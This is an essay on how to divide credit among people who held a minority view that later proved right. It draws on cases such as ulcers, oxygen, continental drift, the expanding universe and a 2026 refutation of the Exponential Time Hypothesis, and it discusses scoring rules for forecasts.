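# Dividing credit among dissenters after a minority view proves right

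## What is there to divide when a minority view proves right?

Credit for a discovery normally goes to whoever made it. This rule is harder to apply when most experts first rejected the discovery, because by the time they accept it, several people can usually show that they had been right. One stated the claim first, another worked it out separately, and another took it up and campaigned for it. A few others tend to have had something close to it, or the right answer for a bad reason. Scientists care a good deal about credit because their careers depend on it. Jeffrey Flier, in *Credit and Priority in Scientific Discovery*, calls it the "currency of the realm" and reports a consensus among sociologists, philosophers and economists that the pursuit of credit makes science more efficient. The same argument can arise outside science, among people who warned about a bank, a bridge or a drug.

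The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes most ulcers of the stomach and the duodenum (the first part of the gut below the stomach), but until the 1990s most doctors blamed excess acid brought on by stress, alcohol or smoking. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), the bacterium accounts for more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ones. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the clinician Barry Marshall, won that year's Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering it and its role in the disease.

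They were not the first to suspect an infection. Berche (2021) describes earlier candidates in *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié de la découverte de l’origine infectieuse*. In the nineteenth century, the German G. Böttcher and the Frenchman Maurice Letulle saw bacteria on ulcerated stomach linings and blamed them for the ulcers. In 1899 Walery Jaworski, in Poland, described spiral bacteria in stomach washings and wondered whether they played a part in disease. A 1954 study of 1,180 stomach samples found no bacteria, apparently because the samples were analysed too late, and this seemed to settle the question. In 1958 John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, cured his own ulcer with antibiotics and concluded that ulcers are infectious.

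### Who counts as having been right

Vindication is the later acceptance, on good evidence, of a claim that most experts once rejected. *The search for superheavy elements*, a 2017 history, argues that a claim must be both justified and broadly recognized to count as a discovery, and that recognition typically takes a public announcement and independent confirmation. By this standard, the infection theory of ulcers was vindicated around 1994, when the US National Institutes of Health accepted it after a controlled trial. This was eleven years after Marshall and Warren published in *The Lancet* and fourteen years after Lykoudis died.

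A dissenter is someone who stated a view against the prevailing one while the question was still open. A doctor who privately suspected bacteria all along but first said so in 1996, after the question was settled, doesn't count.

The originator is the first person known to have stated the vindicated view. Earlier claimants often turn up, as Böttcher and Letulle did for Lykoudis. Who counts as the originator also depends on what exactly the vindicated view was. An independent rediscoverer reached the same view later without learning it from the originator. Warren and Marshall seem to qualify, since hardly anyone outside Greece had heard of Lykoudis and Warren started from what he saw under the microscope.

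A popularizer took the view from others and got it heard, tested or accepted. Marshall did some of this too. The hypothesis was Warren's, and Marshall, a junior doctor looking for a thesis topic, took it up in 1981. He ran the biopsy study with Warren and later drank a broth of the bacteria to show that they could cause the disease. So one person can hold two roles, and it may take some care to say which role earned a particular share of the credit.

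Some people did not quite hold the view that proved right. A person is partly right if some parts of what they said proved true and others false, usually a true conclusion with a false reason. A near miss is a claim that differs in some detail from the one that proved right and, read strictly, is false or weaker. Jaworski's claim is perhaps a near miss of the weaker kind, because he only raised the question.

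### Four things called credit

Even if everyone agreed on the roles, they could still disagree about what each person should get, partly because people use the word "credit" for four things: an acknowledgment of who found something, a reward meant to encourage future work, evidence of a person's judgment, and a label for training an AI system. A person can have one of these without the others.

Lykoudis was acknowledged but not rewarded. After curing himself in 1958, he tried combinations of antibiotics on his patients, patented the best one in 1961 and, by Berche's account, had treated nearly 30,000 people by the time he died in 1980. He ran no controlled trials. The Greek authorities refused to approve the medicine, drug companies turned it down, and a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. In 1964 he sent a paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which rejected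 it in 1966. In their *Lancet* article *John Lykoudis*, Rigas, Feretis and Papavassiliou (1999) called him an unappreciated discoverer of the cause and treatment of ulcers, and Marshall and Warren have also paid tribute to him. These tributes are welcome, but they came far too late to help Lykoudis or encourage him to do more.

Who found something is a separate question from what society should give that person. Acknowledgment depends on getting the history right, although the philosopher Nicholas Rescher grants in *Credit for Making a Discovery* (2005) that we can only read that history from where the field stands today. Reward is a policy decision that the history doesn't settle. A government could accept that Lykoudis was right before Marshall and Warren and still sensibly decide to spend its research money on people who run trials.

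Rescher separates the question of how much credit a discovery earns, which depends on its importance, from the question of how to split that credit, and he considers only the second. He has in mind a group of people who cooperate. If each member did a separable part, he would list their names in order of decreasing share, and if they worked everything out together, he would list them alphabetically. Dissenters don't fit either arrangement very well, because many of them work alone and some never hear of each other.

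Bug bounties, which software companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, are a nearly pure case of reward. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, which covers the Firefox browser, has the stated purpose of encouraging security research, and it pays only for flaws that nobody has reported before. If two outsiders report the same flaw within 48 hours, they split the money, with extra for the better report. For its applications, Mozilla also reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find the flaw, because it generally wants to pay for things it could not have found and fixed without help. The bounty platform Bugcrowd is stricter. Under its *Earning Cash Rewards*, only the first researcher to report a flaw qualifies for cash. Science has a similar priority rule. According to *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), the first discoverer gets the prestige and later ones get little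 or nothing.

A researcher who finds the Firefox flaw independently, four days after somebody else reported it, has done the same work with the same skill. Mozilla pays her nothing, which is defensible given what the money is for, since the company learned nothing new from her report. But a firm thinking of hiring her should be about as impressed as if she had reported the flaw first, because finding it is good evidence of her judgment.

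Immanuel Velikovsky's case lacks evidence of good judgment, even though some of his predictions proved right. Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, argued from ancient myths in *Worlds in Collision* (1950) that Jupiter had thrown out an enormous comet around 1500 BC, which briefly stopped the Earth's rotation as it passed and then became the planet Venus. The Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsy* (2022) recounts that astronomers were appalled, and they were right about the physics. But in a lecture in October 1953, Velikovsky said that Jupiter probably gives off radio noise, and in April 1955 two researchers announced that they had detected strong radio signals from it by chance. He had also said that the surface of Venus must be very hot, and by 1961 measurements pointed to almost 600 kelvin, far above what astronomers had expected.

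In *On the Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus*, a letter to *Science*, the physicist Bargmann and the astronomer Motz (1962) credited Velikovsky with "priority of prediction" on both points, while making clear that they disagreed with his theories. That acknowledgment seems fair. But they also urged scientists to re-examine his other conclusions in view of these successes, which is a different sort of credit because it treats two correct predictions as a sign that his thinking was sound.

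The evidence for that is thin. velikovsky.info's *Velikovsky's predictions* reproduces Carl Sagan's 1977 objection that everything warmer than absolute zero gives off radio waves, that Velikovsky predicted none of the features that make Jupiter's signals unusual, and that the prediction had no essential link to his theory. A writer in The New York Review of Books argued more simply that Velikovsky's books covered so much science and history that it would be astonishing if he were never right.

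Lykoudis's judgment is harder to assess. In *The case of John Lykoudis revisited*, published in Science-Based Medicine, the surgeon David Gorski endorses a colleague's view that being right in hindsight is not enough, and that from the outside Lykoudis behaved just like the many quacks of his day. That seems a little harsh to me, since in 1967 Lykoudis asked the Greek health minister for a trial with 50 patients on his medicine and 50 on the usual treatment.

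Ordinary people seem to distinguish some of these senses. *Intuitive credit attribution and the priority rule* reports three experiments in which people in the UK read short descriptions of priority disputes in science. Participants rated a discoverer as less competent, and gave them less credit, if they might have copied someone else. They felt more grateful to a discoverer who made the finding public, and gave that person more credit too. They favoured the first discoverer more strongly when assigning credit than when rating competence or gratitude. So being first apparently earns some credit beyond what it suggests about ability.

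Training labels are the newest sense of "credit" and the least like the others. A critic model is an AI system whose developers train it to find faults in a claim, a plan or a piece of work. They grade its attempts and adjust the model to fit the grades. The grade on each example is its label. Developers often call this grade a "reward" too, but it brings no one money or recognition.

In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic model assessed another model's solutions, and its score depended on whether its verdicts matched the solutions' known correctness. It would have scored just as well if others had already noticed the same mistake. In a variant, the critic scored by convincing a judge model of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Finding a fault and persuading others of it were separate tasks, even in this very artificial setting.

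Sometimes there is no discoverer to credit. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used an automated process to plant flaws in the designs of published experiments, then had models choose between the original and the tampered version. For some of the correct choices, a second model that had been given the flaw marked whether the first model's reasoning had identified it fully, partly or not at all. The marks were used for testing and not for training, though a developer could easily use such marks as training labels. In either case, a model that finds the flaw has found something the test's makers had already recorded.

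### The dam

Here is an invented example, simple enough to hold all the roles at once. A company plans a dam, and the experts who review the plan call it safe. Drilling later finds a seam of clay under the line of the wall. Wet clay is weak, the wall could slide on it, and the experts now agree that the design is unsafe. Six people had objected before the drilling:

- Ana reported the seam first, in a memo that set out her evidence. She is the originator.
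- Ben found the seam a year later, without knowing about Ana's memo. He is an independent rediscoverer.
- Chloe read Ana's memo and campaigned until the company drilled. She is the popularizer.
- Dev said the dam was unsafe because water would flow over the top. It was unsafe, but not for that reason, so he is partly right.
- Eli said there was a clay seam, but placed it under the spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past a dam. His claim is a near miss.
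- Fay objects to every dam, and she objected to this one.

The company now has to write a report saying who found the problem. It has also set aside money for people who raise warnings, hoping to encourage more warnings. It is planning another dam in the next valley and wants to know whose advice to take. One of its engineers wants to grade the six objections and use them to train a critic model.

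Ben did the same work as Ana and told the company nothing that wasn't already in its files. Without Chloe the memo might still be in a drawer, but without Ana she would have had nothing to campaign about. Dev reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, and anyone who acted on that reason would have built a higher wall on the same clay. Eli identified the right kind of danger but the wrong location, so a crew that drilled only where he pointed would have missed it. Fay was right, but she would have said the same about a sound dam. How much credit should each of them get?

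## Which earlier claims count as the view that proved right?

The company must decide what the drilling proved before it can divide the credit. If the drilling proved that the dam was unsafe, all six objectors were right, including Fay. If it proved that a seam of clay runs under the line of the wall, only Ana, Ben and Chloe were right. Someone who wanted to give Dev credit, or deny it to Eli, could do so by choosing how to word the finding. Historians of science have the same difficulty whenever they ask who discovered something.

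### Oxygen

Some questions of this kind may have no answer. Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued this in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, using the example of the discovery of oxygen, which he thought at least three men could legitimately claim.

The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele was the first of the claimants to prepare a fairly pure sample of oxygen. Kuhn leaves him out because Scheele published only after others had repeatedly announced the discovery, and so had no effect on events. In 1774 the British clergyman and scientist Joseph Priestley collected the gas that red oxide of mercury gives off when heated. He took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. A year later he decided that it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning bodies released. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier also took the gas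 for a purer form of air at first. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main parts of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

A standard test had misled both men. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. In those proportions, ordinary air and oxygen both left about one volume. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. Before that, he had collected oxygen and tested it competently without realizing that it was a new gas.

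Kuhn finds a problem with every way of crediting the discovery of oxygen. Priestley had an impure sample, but if that were enough, everyone who ever bottled air would also have discovered oxygen. Lavoisier had a better idea of what the gas was, but he insisted until his death that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and that the gas formed only when this principle combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, and oxygen had become a standard substance before either date. Kuhn argues that discovering a new sort of thing means recognizing both that it exists and what it is. This takes time and often more than one person, so he thinks choosing an exact date is arbitrary, and often naming a single discoverer is too.

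A historian can divide the credit for oxygen without deciding who discovered it, by crediting Priestley with isolating the gas and Lavoisier with recognizing it as a separate part of the air. In *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, Duerr and Mills agree with Kuhn that discoveries can be long and messy, but they treat this as a practical difficulty. On their reading, Kuhn can claim that the question of who discovered oxygen has no answer in principle only if he adds that rival theories give words such different meanings that nobody can compare their claims. The later accounts of discovery that they review all drop this idea.

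Anyone assigning credit still has to decide how much error to allow a discoverer. Schindler (2015), in *Scientific Discovery*, notes that for Kuhn even Lavoisier had the wrong concept of oxygen. Schindler proposes, as Duerr and Mills quote him, that a discoverer must observe the thing or its direct effects, and must be right about enough of its essential properties to tell it apart from other things. Lavoisier could perhaps keep his claim under that standard, since his mistake about caloric didn't stop him from distinguishing oxygen from ordinary air. Duerr and Mills object that nobody can say which properties are "essential" in fields like biology or geology. That seems right, but it still makes sense to forgive errors that make no difference to what the person had identified.

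### Energy

It is harder to say who discovered the conservation of energy than who discovered oxygen, because oxygen is a single gas and the principle can be stated in many ways. In 1959 Kuhn named twelve people who, in his view, had each independently grasped essential parts of it, most of them around 1840. He called them "pioneers" rather than discoverers because he knew that their ideas differed.

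Katzir's *Employment Before Formulation* (2019) describes how Kuhn grouped the twelve pioneers of the principle of energy conservation. Four (Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz) combined a general principle with calculations. Another four, including the French engineer Sadi Carnot, dealt only with heat and mechanical work, and held that one converts into the other at a fixed rate. The remaining four, including the English physicist Michael Faraday, had no quantity they could calculate.

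Later historians doubted that these people had found the same thing, which Bowler and Morus (2020) point out is required for a simultaneous discovery. Even the word "energy" came into use for the conserved quantity rather late. According to Katzir, the historian Yehuda Elkana argued that an English group studied the efficiency of machines, while a mostly German group studied the heat of animals, and the two reached different results. Kenneth Caneva examined Colding's writings and found that Colding had no concept of energy or its conservation.

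So the number of discoverers depends on how the principle is stated. Perhaps all twelve held that nature's powers turn into one another. About eight held that heat and work convert at a fixed rate. At most four, or three if Caneva is right, held that one measurable quantity stays constant through every natural process.

The list also overstates how independent they were. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a July 2026 history of science conference in Edinburgh, widens the group to twenty and reports that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. *Kuhn Revisited* also reports that Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought. A person can know of someone's work without taking the idea from it, but calling someone an independent rediscoverer requires more evidence if he had read Mayer.

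Katzir also distinguishes people who stated a general law from people who used something like it to get a particular result. Faraday, for instance, attacked the theory that a battery's current comes merely from the contact of two metals. He argued that producing a current takes an equivalent expenditure of something else, which in a battery is chemical action. He deserves credit for this good argument, but it doesn't show that he had stated the conservation of energy, because someone can rely on a principle in one case without asserting that it holds in all of them.

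### The expanding universe

To handle such cases, Duerr and Mills propose the change-driver account, which defines a scientific discovery as a result that significantly advances its field and meets three conditions. The result must pose or solve a well-defined problem, someone must have justified it sufficiently, and it must add to knowledge by extending, deepening or correcting it, or by introducing something wholly new. Speculation about other universes doesn't currently qualify because it lacks sufficient justification. Repeating an old experiment usually doesn't qualify because it only makes people surer of what they already knew.

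Duerr and Mills then separate discoveries by where the problem came from. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron had an odd solution with a positive charge, and working out what it meant was a theoretical discovery. Carl Anderson made an empirical discovery in 1932, when he saw tracks in a cloud chamber that looked like those of an electron with the wrong charge. Both men can be said to have discovered the positron, but they solved different problems. Showing that a theoretical idea explains an observed fact is a third kind, which Duerr and Mills call synthetic.

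The test case is the expansion of the universe. In 2018 the International Astronomical Union voted, with 78% in favour, to rename Hubble's law the Hubble–Lemaître law. Under this law, a galaxy's light shifts towards red in proportion to its distance, which suggests that the galaxy is moving away.

The American astronomer Vesto Slipher began measuring the spectral shifts of galaxies in 1909 and found that most of those he looked at seemed to be receding, and unusually fast. In 1922 the Russian mathematician Alexander Friedmann showed that Einstein's theory of gravity allows a family of expanding universes, but he treated this as mathematics and cited no astronomical data. The Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître independently found much the same solutions in 1927 and proposed that the real universe expands and that this causes the redshifts. He derived the proportional relationship between a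 galaxy's distance and its speed, and estimated its constant from other people's measurements. Einstein told him that the physics was "abominable". Edwin Hubble, who never clearly accepted that the universe is expanding, published evidence for the relationship in 1929, using his own distances and largely Slipher's velocities. His second paper, written with Milton Humason in 1931, removed most remaining doubts about the relationship.

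Duerr and Mills therefore divide the credit. They would name the law after Slipher, Hubble and (a little less certainly) Humason, who established the pattern in the data. They credit Lemaître with interpreting the pattern as expansion. The conclusion that the universe is expanding was not well supported until the 1950s or 1960s, and they regard it as the work of a community. A single label for the whole episode would credit Hubble with a view he declined to hold. Their answer is better than the Union's because it credits each person with something he did.

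The account is much less convincing about people nobody listened to. Carl Wirtz announced a relation between the speed and brightness of galaxies before Hubble did, but Duerr and Mills disqualify him because the leading specialists did not take him seriously. Knut Lundmark found a mostly proportional relation by 1925. They exclude him partly for his errors and his reliance on a single method, which is fair, and partly because his contemporaries ignored him. Lemaître had published in French in an obscure journal, and apparently no other scientist cited the paper until 1930. He then wrote to the British astronomer Arthur Eddington, who had received a copy years before and forgotten about it. On this account, Lemaître had only a "potential" discovery until Eddington spread the word. If the letter had gone astray, Lemaître might have received no credit, even though his claims and his reasons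 for them would have been the same.

Duerr and Mills openly accept this consequence and attribute it to luck. That suits their purpose, because they are asking what moved science forward and don't consider being first essential. But dissenters have not yet persuaded the field, so a definition that requires uptake will leave out many of the people whose claims are at issue here. Duerr and Mills also apply the definition unevenly. Astronomers ignored Friedmann too, yet he counts as a co-discoverer of the expanding solutions because they eventually noticed his work along with Lemaître's.

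The condition about justification is also flexible, because Duerr and Mills let the historian use either the standards of evidence of the time or today's. A strict historian could reject Lemaître's claim altogether. Einstein's theory was poorly tested until the 1950s, expanding models implied that the universe was younger than the Earth, and in 1929 Fritz Zwicky explained the same redshifts by supposing that light loses energy as it travels. Duerr and Mills use these facts to show that under stricter accounts of discovery, no one counts as the discoverer.

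### Continental drift

Until the 1960s, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move. They now accept that the Earth's outer shell is made up of rigid plates that carry the continents, that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads away from them, and that old sea floor sinks into the Earth at deep trenches. This theory took more than fifty years to develop, and nobody had all of it at the start.

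The American geologist Frank Taylor published a theory of moving continents in 1910, mainly to explain how mountain ranges formed. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* traces the theory to his earlier idea that the Earth had captured the Moon, and that the Moon's tides then sped up the Earth's rotation and pulled the continents from the poles towards the equator.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, recalled in *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* that the idea came to him in 1910, when he saw on a map that the coastlines on either side of the Atlantic matched. The Geological Society's *100 years of mobilism* dates this to Christmas and adds that he did not then know of Taylor or of others who had noticed the match. He then collected evidence from fossils, rocks and ancient climates. Wegener had other rivals besides Taylor, but *To Reconcile Historical Geology with Isostasy* judges his treatment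 by far the best developed and most extensively researched.

Wegener was right that the continents had moved but wrong about how. He thought they pushed through the ocean floor, driven by tides and a weak force from the Earth's rotation, but critics calculated that these forces were far too small. His estimate of the continents' speed was roughly a hundred times too high. *The Continental Drift Controversy*, a history of the debate, dates the argument over the mechanism from 1921 to 1951.

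By the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a better explanation, that radioactive heat keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating and that these currents carry the continents. Geologists now believe something close to this, though they attribute much of the motion to the weight of the sinking plates. Alexander du Toit both popularized Wegener's theory and supplied evidence for it. He took it up in South Africa, went to South America to compare the rocks, and argued the case in *Our Wandering Continents* (1937). In Australia, Samuel Warren Carey defended drift in the 1950s, when it was deeply unfashionable, and saw that oceans widen at their ridges. But he did not believe that old sea floor sinks, so he concluded that the Earth was expanding.

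Harry Hess of Princeton proposed in 1962 that the sea floor moves away from the ridges like a conveyor belt. He called his paper "an essay in geopoetry". The European Geosciences Union credits the term "sea floor spreading" to Robert Dietz, who had used it in 1961.

Geologists lacked a way to check whether the seafloor was spreading. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and lava takes on the direction of the field as it cools. If new seafloor keeps forming at a ridge and moving outwards, the rock on each side should show matching stripes of alternating magnetization. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, worked this out and sent the idea to two journals in early 1963. Both rejected it as too speculative, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. That September, *Nature*, one of the two, published essentially the same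 hypothesis from Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain.

The Linda Hall Library's *Drummond Matthews* attributes Morley's rejection to a lack of data. Vine and Matthews did have a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean. But Malinverno, writing for a memorial to the oceanographer Walter Pitman, notes that the hypothesis first appeared without a close comparison to measured stripes. Vine and a colleague made that comparison only in 1965. Most geologists now name the hypothesis after Vine, Matthews and Morley.

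The originator changes with the wording here too:

| If the view that proved right is that... | ...the earliest claimant among these people is |
|---|---|
| continents move | Taylor, 1910 |
| slow currents of hot rock carry them | Holmes, late 1920s |
| new sea floor forms at ridges and old floor sinks at trenches | Dietz and Hess, 1961–62 |
| magnetic stripes record the spreading | Morley, early 1963 |

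### Four tests for a match

Whoever divides the credit should therefore write down the vindicated claim first, before looking at who would benefit. It should be as detailed as the purpose requires and no more. Then they can compare each earlier statement with it:

- Same conclusion: if the accepted claim is true, is the earlier one true as well, read as people would have read it at the time?
- Same reason: did the person believe it on grounds that still hold up?
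- Same prediction: would someone who acted on the earlier claim have looked in the right place and expected the right result?
- Specific enough to have been wrong: could some finding have shown that the person was mistaken?

Morley's statement passes all four tests. A statement that fails the last test shouldn't count as a match, however well it seems to fit afterwards. Velikovsky's prediction of radio noise from Jupiter probably fails it if Carl Sagan was right that every warm body emits some. Fay's objection also fails, because no survey of this valley would have changed it. A statement that passes the last test but only some of the others is a partial match, and how much credit it should get is a separate question.

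"Reason" can mean the evidence for a claim or the cause of the thing claimed, and the two are easily confused. Wegener was wrong about the cause, but the fossils and coastlines he cited were real evidence that the continents had moved, and that evidence didn't depend on the mechanism he proposed.

Dev doesn't have this defence, because overflowing water was his only ground for calling the dam unsafe. He counts as right only if the vindicated claim is the bare verdict "unsafe". He was wrong about the reason, and about the prediction too, since anyone who believed him would have raised the wall. A flood calculation could have refuted him, so he did make a real claim about this dam, but it was a different claim from Ana's.

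Eli is closer. He expected a clay seam and understood why clay is dangerous, and a borehole under the spillway would have proved him wrong. His claim counts if the company writes the correct view as "there is weak clay under the works", but not if it writes "there is weak clay under the wall". The narrower wording seems right for a report on who found the fault, because the fault was under the wall. It would also help to know how Eli reached his view. If he had seen clay in the river bank and misjudged which way it ran, he shared some of Ana's evidence, but if he guessed, the resemblance to her memo is partly luck.

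These tests don't distinguish Ana from Chloe, whose claim matches the memo exactly because she repeated it. They show who held the view, but the company needs dates and records to work out where each person got it.

### Old statements and hindsight

A sceptic might say that no one can judge earlier claims fairly once the answer is known. People who know that the continents moved will read continental drift into any early remark about coastlines, and they will search for such remarks only because the theory was accepted.

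People are sometimes credited with a view they never held. Writers on continental drift, for example, often trace the idea to the English philosopher Francis Bacon in 1620. A letter to the *Geological Magazine*, *Francis Bacon and Continental Drift*, calls this attribution "evidently false" and blames careless reading. Bacon mentioned the shapes of Africa and South America briefly, in a passage about resemblances in nature that also compared a tree's roots with its branches. Rupke, in *Continental drift before 1900* (1970), found that the claims for Bacon and other early thinkers did not survive close scrutiny, and that the few who did express the idea thought of it as a catastrophe.

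But the historians who exposed the mistake also knew that continental drift had been accepted, and they found the mistake by reading the text. Bacon's remark fails the fourth test because it would have been just as true if the continents had never moved. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius passes that test. In 1596 he suggested that earthquakes and floods had torn the Americas away from Europe and Africa, which would have been false if the continents had always been where they are now. His suggestion matches the claim that the continents were once together, but not the claim that they are still moving, since a single catastrophe gives no reason to expect further movement.

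Careful reading helps less in choosing the vindicated claim itself. Kuhn remarks that if chemists today still thought of oxygen as air without phlogiston, nobody would hesitate to say that Priestley had discovered it. Earlier claims are always compared with the view that researchers in the field accept now, so if they change their minds, some of the credit may have to go to someone else.

The dam company is better placed than the historians because it has all six objections on file, dated before the drilling. It could give them to an engineer who doesn't know the result and ask where each objection would have led her to drill.

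## How much is a partly right or nearly right claim worth?

People can be partly right by giving the truth some probability but not enough, like a reviewer who calls a dam safe but admits a 30% chance that it isn't. They can also make a definite claim that is false but close to the truth, as Eli did when he put the clay under the spillway. Weather forecasters have had good ways to grade probabilities since the 1950s. Philosophers have been trying since the 1960s to measure how close a false claim is to the truth, and they still disagree about how.

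### Grading a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once people know the outcome. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability that someone gave to a claim, and x is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. The logarithmic score depends only on q, the probability that the person gave to what actually happened:

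Log score = −log₂ q

The Brier score and the log score are both penalties, so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the log score is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability given to the true outcome adds one bit. Someone who gave that outcome 50% gets 1 bit, and someone who gave it 25% gets 2. The Brier score for a single claim never exceeds 1, but the log score has no upper limit. Anyone who gave the true outcome 0% gets an infinite log penalty, which no later success can offset.

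Under both rules, people can expect to do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 70% chance of clay. If she says so, she has a 70% chance of a Brier score of 0.09 and a 30% chance of 0.49, which averages 0.21. If she claims to be certain, her average is 0.30. Honesty does better here only because the Brier formula squares the gap between forecast and outcome. If the penalty were the gap itself, she would average 0.42 by being honest and 0.30 by claiming certainty, so she would do better to exaggerate. That would be a bad rule for dissenters, who already have many reasons to overstate their confidence.

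### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a claim about how hard certain puzzles are for computers. Years earlier, a well-known sceptic of ETH had put numbers on his doubts, which dissenters rarely do.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe the puzzle in terms of on/off switches. Each rule names at most three switches and a position for each, and a setting of all the switches obeys the rule if it puts at least one of those switches in its named position. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting obeys every rule. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches, which is too many to try. Researchers found faster methods, and the tables in Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* show the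 best running time falling from about 1.84ⁿ in 1979 to about 1.31ⁿ in 2011. All of these running times still grow exponentially with n.

According to ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, the time must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power δn, for some fixed fraction δ above zero. The strong form, SETH, concerns puzzles with longer rules. Under SETH, the time needed approaches 2ⁿ as the permitted length increases, so no method is much better than trying every setting. SETH implies ETH, so anyone who refutes ETH also refutes SETH.

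The new algorithms work for rules of any fixed length and take time 2 to the power of roughly n log log n / √log n (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026). As n grows, that exponent falls below every fixed fraction of n, so both hypotheses are false.

Most of the field had expected otherwise. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) still described both hypotheses as widely believed. In *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"*, Indyk (2016) reported that he and most of the people he had asked thought SETH was true, though he added that this opinion was far from universal.

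Ryan Williams of MIT was the best-known doubter. In his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he said that he believed SETH was false and that this was a minority opinion, and joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime. His 2019 paper *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* covered a range of open questions, and its table, as reprinted by Seto, gave ETH a 70% chance of being true and SETH 25%. After the refutation, Williams told AFP that he had not fully believed ETH and "felt vindicated" (The Standard, 2026).

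In a yes-or-no vote on ETH, a person with Williams's probability estimates would have voted yes and been wrong. Scoring those estimates requires someone to compare him with. Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, disputed some of Williams's figures but didn't mention ETH, so an invented colleague, Gus, who gave ETH a 95% chance of being true, stands in for the majority.

| | Probability that ETH is true | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
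|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 70% | 0.49 | 1.74 |
| Gus | 95% | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| Someone with no idea | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Williams easily beats Gus under either rule, but he does worse than someone who had no idea, as he should, because he thought ETH was more likely true than not. He does much better on SETH, where his 25% gets a Brier score of 0.06 and a log score of 0.42 bits, so his vindication is mainly about SETH.

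Whether Williams was right depends on which version of SETH he meant. Brunner and colleagues point out that a version with no limit on the length of the rules is still open. If Williams had meant that version, nobody could say yet whether he was right. But his slides define SETH by rules of fixed length, and the new algorithms refute that version.

### Splitting the score between SETH and ETH

Williams gave SETH a 75% chance of being false and ETH a 30% chance. Since ETH can be false only if SETH is, his 30% is a product:

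0.30 = 0.75 × 0.40

The 0.40 is the probability he implicitly gave to ETH being false if SETH was false. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, his log score is exactly the sum of a part for SETH and a part for ETH. The Brier score doesn't split this way.

Two invented colleagues, Gus and Hana, are equally sure of ETH, but Gus gives SETH an 80% chance of being true and Hana gives it 20%.

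| | SETH false | ETH false, if SETH is | ETH false overall | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 75% | 40% | 30% | 0.42 + 1.32 = 1.74 |
| Gus | 20% | 25% | 5% | 2.32 + 2.00 = 4.32 |
| Hana | 80% | 6.25% | 5% | 0.32 + 4.00 = 4.32 |

Williams leads Gus by 2.58 bits, and about three quarters of that lead comes from SETH. Hana beats Gus by 2 bits on SETH, so her half of the dissent was worth 2 bits, the credit she would have earned if somebody had refuted SETH alone.

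But she loses the same 2 bits on ETH and ends up tied with Gus, because she was extremely sure of ETH. If they had learned only that SETH was false, she would still have been about 94% confident in ETH, while Gus would have dropped to 75%. The tie may look unfair, since she was right about SETH and he was wrong about everything. Anyone who wants to give Hana credit for doubting SETH has to score that claim separately and accept that the scores will no longer add up to the score for the whole.

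These scores don't depend on a person's reasons. Seto, a computer scientist at Hokkaido University, also believed that SETH was false and won a grant to try to refute it. He admitted that he had no real evidence and just found SETH hard to believe. If he had written down 25%, he would have received the same score as Williams.

Williams had reasons for doubting SETH, though they were not especially strong. In Peterman's interview *MIT Complexity Theorist*, he said he first doubted it because other problems of the same general kind had faster algorithms and he saw nothing special about this one. Later he kept doubting it partly because his attempts to refute it, though they kept failing, led to other results. One failed attempt in 2010 led him to a proof that settled a notorious open problem about the power of simple circuits. That work would have been just as valuable if SETH had turned out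 to be true, so he should get credit for it regardless of how accurate his forecasts were.

### Giving credit for being close

Hana's problem is that the log score depends only on the probability she gave to what happened, not on how she spread the rest. The Brier score also counts the other probabilities, but not which outcomes they were on. Neither score measures how close those outcomes were to the actual one, which is important when the outcomes have an order.

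The hypotheses about 3SAT and its relatives do have an order, from hardest to easiest:

1. SETH is true.
2. SETH is false, but ETH is true.
3. ETH is false, but P ≠ NP. (P ≠ NP means that no algorithm can solve 3SAT in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n.)
4. P = NP.

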